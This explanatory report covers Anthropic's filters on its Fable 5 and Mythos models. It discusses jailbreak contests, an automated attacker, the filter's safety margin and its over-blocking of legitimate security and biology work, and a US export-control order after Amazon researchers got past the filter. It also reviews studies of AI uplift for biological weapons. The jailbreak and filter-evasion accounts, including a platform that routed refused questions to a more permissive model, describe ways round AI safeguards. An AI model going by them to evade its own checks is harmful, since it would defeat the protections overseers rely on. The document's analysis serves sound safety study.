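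Anthropic's main result on disguised attacks is that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden security tasks at once. Details in the system card make this somewhat less impressive. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts in a public contest, where contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Both contests prohibited some methods open to real attackers, such as automated attacks through the API. The UK's AI Security Institute made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test and was still testing at launch.

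Anthropic also built an automated attacker and ran it against several models on the same short security tasks. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual filters. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same for every model, this comparison is better evidence of improvement than the number of hours. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it hopes to detect any successful jailbreak before anyone can use it widely. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SecurityWeek that the protections were speed bumps rather than barricades, which is close to Anthropic's own view.

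### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity filter is meant to block both clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for flaws, which could serve attack or defence. The filter also has a safety margin beyond these, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

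Filters make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. With a wide margin, the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, so a small misjudgement is less likely to let a dangerous one through. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, since someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the probably harmless work inside the margin.

How much the margin burdens legitimate users depends heavily on how rare attackers are. The following example, whose figures are all invented, compares a strict filter with a looser one when 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious.

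| Invented example | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious sessions caught | 99% | 90% |
| Share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 4% | 0.5% |
| Malicious sessions stopped | 99 | 90 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions stopped | 39,996 | about 5,000 |
| Harmless sessions stopped for each malicious one | 404 | about 56 |

The strict filter stops 99% of malicious sessions and 4% of harmless ones, yet only about one in 405 of the sessions it stops is malicious. This is because 4% of the 999,900 harmless sessions is about 40,000, far more than the total number of malicious sessions.

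Loosening the filter spares about 35,000 harmless sessions and lets nine more malicious ones through. The strict setting therefore stops about 3,900 extra harmless sessions for each extra malicious one. If a user loses ten minutes each time a harmless session is stopped, users lose roughly 650 hours for each extra malicious session stopped. That would be little time to lose to prevent an attack that shuts down a hospital, but a lot to stop an amateur who would have failed anyway. Fallback reduces the loss because many users get a good answer from Opus with almost no delay. A wide margin is therefore easier to justify with fallback than with outright refusals.

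Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 10% chance of getting past the strict filter at least once, and about a 65% chance with the looser one. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated blocks may draw attention to an account. Still, the nine extra sessions in the example probably understate how much the looser setting would help a persistent attacker.

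### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves out

Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai called this a false positive rate of roughly 5%. Anthropic's figure also includes sessions in which the filters were right to trigger. But if attackers are nearly as rare as in the example, almost all the affected sessions belonged to harmless users, and the false positive rate is close to Anthropic's figure.

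The average also hides large differences between users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that security analysts and biologists account for 2% of sessions and trigger the filters in 80% of theirs, while everyone else triggers them in 2%. The overall average would be 3.6%. Anthropic's figure could be accurate even if Fable 5 were almost useless to specialists, and its launch post gives no breakdown by occupation. The figure also counts a day-long session only once, even if Opus wrote most of the answers, and leaves out specialists who give up and choose Opus from the start.

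Early reports from users are consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a general audience, had rarely encountered the filters when he published *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. But when a reporter for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) asked about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online, the conversation switched to Opus.

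Security specialists complained most. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user "downgraded", although writing secure code is ordinary good practice. If programmers learn that the word "secure" gets them a weaker model, they have a reason to leave it out. Another researcher complained in the same article that "even asking for a code review" triggered the filters. Khera said that in his company's tests legitimate security requests triggered the filters far more often than 5% of the time, including requests for impact analysis and mentions of CVEs (the public catalogue numbers of known flaws), both routine in defensive work. He gave no counts, and people who meet a block are more likely to complain than people who don't, so these reports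 cannot show how often legitimate requests were blocked.

Suiche thought that the filter was reacting to security vocabulary. 10a Labs, one of the firms that tested the filters for Anthropic, tried to get a model to write ransomware and found that the filters picked up the broader pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. Both could be right, because a filter that recognises that pattern may still react to isolated words when its safety margin is wide.

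A mistaken switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 does little harm on routine work, where Krell said the two models were close to equal. For harder work, he cited results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, on which Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. A programmer whose long, difficult job moves to Opus halfway through therefore loses much of what they chose Fable 5 for.

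### The alternative of a later release

Anthropic's main defence is that making the filters more precise would have delayed the model's release. In the month before the launch, it had already moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the security safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first. She acknowledged to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the filters might block some harmless requests, but said Anthropic wanted to make the model available "in a safe manner as soon as we could".

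Delaying the launch would have kept Fable 5 from everyone, including the great majority who never triggered a filter. Security analysts and biologists would have had to use Opus 4.8 either way. Anthropic also expected stored conversations from real use to help it find false positives. Some people in security agreed with this approach, including a researcher at an AI security startup who told TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the filters over time.

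This argument works well for the average user, but less well for specialists. They were no worse off in absolute terms than the day before, but some of their competitors in Glasswing now had Mythos 5. Penn could not give a clear timeline for wider access to the model, and individual security researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until October.

Another option, besides a delay, was to launch Fable 5 to the public with the same broad filters and open verified access for specialists on the same day. Vetting takes staff and time, so this might also have delayed the launch, though perhaps only briefly. Anthropic had business reasons not to wait. Nolan noted that it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. The company's safety reasoning may still be sound, but the broad filters mainly hindered specialists, while Anthropic benefited from launching early.

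Anthropic later narrowed the security filter and said that Fable 5.1 would let users look for flaws in source code. It also extended the system to cheaper models. The current version of *Refusals and fallback* also covers Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 can scan source code for flaws but may fall back to Opus 4.8 when a user asks for an exploit or a penetration test.

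## The US export-control order on Fable 5 and the dispute over finding software flaws

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put it under export control because researchers had got past its security filter. The dispute that followed was mostly about searching software for flaws, which is the first step in many attacks and also everyday work for defenders.

The White House had already set up a voluntary procedure for new models in its 2 June executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Under the order, developers can share their most capable models with the government before public release, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies pool information about software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites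 a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that nobody objected.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filter, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

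Accounts of the next day differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter also gave no specifics.

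The order barred all foreign nationals, abroad or in the US, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Steptoe explained that US rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign user, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Vetted defenders therefore lost Mythos 5 as well. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

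### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted reluctantly. He wanted the order lifted as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

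The security argument for the order is reasonable. In April, Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from the public because of its hacking abilities. If outsiders got past Fable 5's filter within three days, officials had reason to wonder what else the filter would let through, even if the first results were harmless. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

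Officials may also have feared that an attack was already under way. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* described the basis for that suspicion as unclear. Good evidence of such use would explain the 90-minute deadline much better than Amazon's report does.

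Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That history may have made officials less patient, but it doesn't explain the order by itself, because the complaint came from Amazon.

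### The replies from Anthropic and security experts

Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws from Amazon's report. Many of them, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model tested could also produce the report's one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. The outputs in Amazon's report therefore provided almost no uplift over what weaker models could provide.

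Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the test covered only the flaws in the report. The test is good evidence that this leak was harmless, but it is weaker evidence on the officials' other worry, that the same method might work on something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the filters from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

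Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included security staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders already used other models for the same work. They also wrote that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

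The signatories' claim that these models were nothing special is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's publicity. The company still describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, suggested to Scientific American that emphasizing its models' power was now hurting the company. Both claims can be true only if Fable 5's filters blocked the abilities that made the model special.

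Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Her opinion is therefore better informed than a general protest, although Anthropic chose her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She argued that defenders need a model to find bugs, explain why they matter and check that a patch works, and called such help "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security", as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’*. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

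Moussouris is right that the task is ordinary defensive work, but that does not make it safe. A list of unpatched flaws is useful to whoever acts on it first, and in 2026 maintainers were already struggling to keep up with the flaws AI had found for them. Her argument is stronger when combined with Anthropic's comparison, because if attackers could get the same list from several other models, withdrawing Fable 5 mainly slowed down the people using it to fix flaws.

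### The comparison with encryption controls

Swire compared the order to US policy in the early 1990s, when the government treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export, though companies could use strong encryption at home. The Clinton administration loosened many of the rules later in the decade. Moussouris made the same comparison, joking that opponents of the order should print T-shirts labeled as munitions. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back had put three lines of encryption code on a shirt, with a notice that nobody could legally take it out of the country.

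The comparison is strongest on the harm to allies. Swire pointed out that attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad, so "if major European banks go down, that hurts the United States". Woodward called the order a "very blunt instrument" and feared that it would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, over whom the US government has no influence.

The two cases differ in other ways. Anyone could copy the code on Back's shirt, but Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled and could switch off in an evening, so the government could enforce this order far more easily than the old encryption rules. Encryption also mainly protects people, while finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. But as with the earlier rules, foreigners could get much the same thing elsewhere, and models that anyone can download make this problem worse.

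### The price of the settlement

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove described as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government and Anthropic had spent the two weeks ensuring that the model had "alignment" with US interests.

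Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the technique, though she correctly predicted that blocking it would hinder legitimate work.

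The restrictions also hurt people with no interest in security, because nearly every programmer debugs code. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the cause was a filter passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not a change to Fable 5 itself.

The gain in security was probably small. Anthropic considered the reported behaviour routine defensive work that had only entered the safety margin. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, though it has its own filters. The new filter did more to secure a political settlement than to protect against hackers. But it helped end the order and restore everyone else's access to the model, which may well have been worth some extra interruptions for programmers.

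Anthropic also promised the government more involvement in future releases. Officials will get early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before public release. The company will notify them of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for their research and take part in the clearinghouse created by the June executive order. These promises are voluntary, but an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic says such rules should be set in law and apply equally to all leading developers.

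### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The June proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
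| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

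Amazon's finding shows how much the weighting of the criteria matters. On Anthropic's evidence, it would score low on capability gain and breadth. But Anthropic's officials had told the government that the technique was relatively simple, which suggests a higher score on at least one of the other two criteria. Someone who gives priority to capability gain and breadth would have fixed the filter without urgency, while someone who gives priority to the other two might have wanted the model offline that night. Capability gain is the most sensible criterion to put first, since an easy route to something freely available does little damage. But it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, so a version of the criteria agreed with governments and rivals would be more credible. In a later, fuller post, Anthropic invited criticism from academia, industry, civil society and governments.

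The scores also depend on tests that take time. Anthropic had to run Amazon's examples through other models to show that the gain was small, and the government had given it 90 minutes.

### What Fable allows now

Anthropic changed the rule on 1 September, announcing in the system card for Fable 5.1 that all users could use the model to search source code for flaws, as they already could with Opus 5. Within three months, the public had regained most of the capability that had caused alarm in June, on a model better at hacking than Fable 5. Writing exploits remained prohibited.

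Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1, yet said that the new filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Both can be true because the company counts only unintended blocks as false positives. The filter blocks harmless requests inside the margin by design, so those blocks are not counted, though users lose just as much time. Fable 5.1's filter still triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

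One way to measure the filters' remaining effect on legitimate work, without having to define a mistake, is to compare models that differ only in their filters. Anthropic published results for two such models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the security filters, although the tasks had nothing to do with security.

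Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Pogorelec does not list searching source code for flaws among the blocked tasks, so the permission from September probably still stands. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

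In early tests in Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1. The figure includes correct blocks, so the drop could partly reflect a more lenient filter, although Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Since attackers are rare among users, most of the requests that are no longer blocked probably come from people doing legitimate work.

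### Whether finding and exploiting can be separated

The current rule depends on developers being able to give everyone help with finding flaws while withholding help with exploiting them. A good argument for drawing the line there is that models differ much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Mythos 5 was about ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at turning known Firefox crashes into exploits. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, rediscovered 81.3%. Blocking help with exploits therefore withholds more that an attacker could not get from a weaker model than blocking help with finding flaws would. However, the two comparisons use different generations of Opus, which exaggerates the contrast.

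Published flaws may also be easier to find than new ones. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had produced roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches of Firefox. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had escaped every other leading model the firm tried. If that holds for software in general, a model that is better at finding flaws also helps attackers find ones that other models miss. The case for leaving this ability open to everyone then rests more on the benefit to defenders than on the claim that attackers gain little from it.

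The boundary is least clear for a proof of concept, a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real. Stamos told Axios that this was what had alarmed the White House. He said such code can serve as a blueprint for a break-in but also helps security teams understand what they have to protect. He drew the line at turning proofs of concept into complete attacks that run without human help, which only the Mythos models could do. Anthropic's June tests partly support him, since even its smallest model could produce the single demonstration in Amazon's report. Exploiting a simple flaw takes little skill beyond that needed to find it, so a filter can mainly hold back long and difficult attacks.

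An attacker can also find a flaw with Fable and have another model write the exploit. The filter then protects only as long as no unrestricted model can write that exploit. Permitting the search for flaws only in source code helps a little, because outsiders usually have only the compiled version of a commercial program, but it doesn't protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for Enterprise customers, separates the two by restricting its output instead of judging each request. For each flaw, it returns a description, ratings of the flaw's severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested repair, which a person must approve. Customers cannot ask it for an exploit, so it does not help an independent researcher who has to prove that a flaw found with Fable is exploitable.

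## Evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Nobody can directly test how much AI helps people make a biological weapon, so researchers measure how much it helps with harmless tasks that require similar skills. They then have to judge how far the results apply to a real attack. This differs from the dispute over Fable 5, where Anthropic could measure how much the jailbreak had revealed by giving weaker models the same task.

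The older fear is that a chatbot could make up for an amateur's lack of training. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this on novices, with quite different results. Anthropic's broad limits on Fable 5 are also meant to address a newer fear, that the best models could speed up the work of trained scientists. There is less public evidence for this.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study run by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could search the internet and watch videos, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the filters switched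 off.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that gene therapists use. The researchers told participants what to produce but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

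The range is this wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few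 participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do unaided and how much AI would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers that might have welcomed a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main measure beforehand, which left little room to adjust it afterwards.

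### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect with models of the same generation. Most of the team worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs for biological problems in eight sets of tasks. They had up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

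The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself therefore rose by a smaller but still large factor of about 3.6.

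The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. It was only partly randomised, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes both studies as randomised trials. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who had studied science and could program, usually did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Alternating lets the researchers compare each person with themselves, but it means that the results for six of the eight sets of tasks come from the same ten people.

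Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because some test questions may never have triggered a safeguard, and participants whom the models refused may not have mentioned it. The finding also concerns the safeguards of mid-2025, which were much narrower than those on Fable 5.

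### Why the two studies disagree

The ranges overlap slightly, so the results do not flatly contradict each other. The bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range, converted roughly to the laboratory trial's scale, is a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy, just below the top of the laboratory range. But it is more likely that AI really does help less with laboratory work than with tasks on a screen.

Language models are best at answering written questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The novices in the laboratory could also use o3, but they still had to keep their samples free of contamination and notice when cells looked unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Uploading photographs might have helped, but 40% of the AI group never did.

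Novices are also poor judges of the answers they get. In the laboratory task of joining pieces of DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were correct no more often. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices sometimes overruled good advice or failed to ask for it.

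A written test gives credit for each right answer, whereas one serious mistake can ruin weeks of laboratory work. Measuring only finished work can therefore hide progress, while scoring each answer separately can exaggerate how close someone is to a working result.

One long virology task in the computer study was an exception to the uplift. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 58% while those with it scored 53%. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable, but it fits the idea that AI helps novices largely by finding the right literature for them.

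### Anthropic's tests of newer models

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. For newer models, the public has to rely mainly on tests that developers run or commission.

Anthropic's test on the shell of the gene-therapy virus used 1,000 variants that the company Dyno Therapeutics had never published, so no model could have memorised the answers. The score is the chance that a model ranks a variant whose shell assembles properly above one whose shell does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version of the test.

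Several older Claude models had also beaten the specialised protein model used for comparison. Mythos 5 stood out when Anthropic supplied data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead a model that relied on them too heavily. Earlier models did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about as well. Anthropic interpreted this as better scientific judgment. But the comparison used the protein model in its simplest form, and no human specialists took the test. Assembly is also the easiest property of such a shell to predict, and Anthropic calls the skill necessary but insufficient for designing new viruses.

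A second test does compare the model with people. Dyno had given 57 people from the top of the US job market in AI and biology a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, and asked them to predict the scores of other sequences. Mythos 5 did better than about 90% of the participants. The task is a standard part of drug design, so the result is better evidence of the model's value to science than of its usefulness for weapons.

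Anthropic's strongest evidence about experts comes from an exercise in plant protection. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

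Anthropic concluded that the model might have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show whether the specialists would have won without it. The ranking could also be luck, because if all six teams were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The time saved is more impressive, but the graders only estimated it.

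In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan imaginary attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts in other tests said the model was fast and its coverage of the literature was excellent, but it tended to produce overcomplicated designs, gave overoptimistic plans and sometimes made up data. Nobody built any of the designs, so Anthropic does not know whether they would have worked.

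In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new types of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve the team's chances. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", but published no new measurements with this claim. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic again placed the model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

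The June and August statements are compatible because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing the rare specialist whom the threshold describes. But this also means Anthropic restricts biology more broadly than its own threshold requires.

### The researchers Anthropic blocked

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do, but not whether anyone wants to misuse it. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in its March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* that adversary states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, and that some will probably keep investing in production and delivery. Anthropic cites the assessment's warning that advances such as gene editing "could lead to novel biological threats". But the agencies also wrote that most states with such programmes developed the weapons for limited uses, such as targeted killings and special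 operations. These uses are a serious threat, but a different one from a global epidemic.

On 10 September Anthropic published its own evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The most worrying case was in May, when a filter blocked a request for help applying for a grant to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A military institute was to do the work, though the application looked civilian. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

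In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic thinks the researcher gained little beyond clerical help and some planning. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, mostly with stated medical aims. The filters let most of this through because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons.

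Anthropic was fairly sure what the account users had asked for but much less sure why. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because they were used from an unsupported region. When it searched a month of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not take the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

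Outsiders can check very little of this because they cannot see the conversations and have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. The secrecy is defensible, since naming innocent scientists could have ruined or endangered them. Anthropic says it passed findings from the first case to governments and other AI developers, who may be able to test its account.

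Even if the reports are accurate, these cases are better evidence that scientists want AI help than that the help made them more capable. None involved a Fable or Mythos model. The cases show that state-linked scientists doing dual-use work went to some trouble to use American AI, and they suggest that filters can push such users onto weaker models. They also show the limits of one company's filter, because the platform in the first case took questions that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model.

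### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological weapon. An attacker also needs hands-on skill, equipment and materials. The laboratory trial supports the first point, and it probably made the novices' work easier than an attacker's would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project.

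Attackers who lack genetic material may have to order it, and many companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. Anthropic tested whether models could design orders that would escape this check. Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for two of ten targets. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern is success on all ten. The test was done entirely on computers, but it suggests that screening remains a real obstacle, at least where companies apply it. Governments could strengthen screening without restricting biologists' use of AI.

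These obstacles matter much less to a state. A government laboratory already has the staff, equipment and materials, and the September cases involved trained scientists, some of whom probably already had the viruses. Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes considerable expertise, so experts are best placed to benefit even though they need the least help. Trials on novices are therefore a poor guide to the risk from experts, and there is no public equivalent of the Active Site trial for experts.

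Filters are also a weak defence against such a state. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated and determined government could have a significant chance of gaining unfiltered access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic does not think governments are currently making this a priority.

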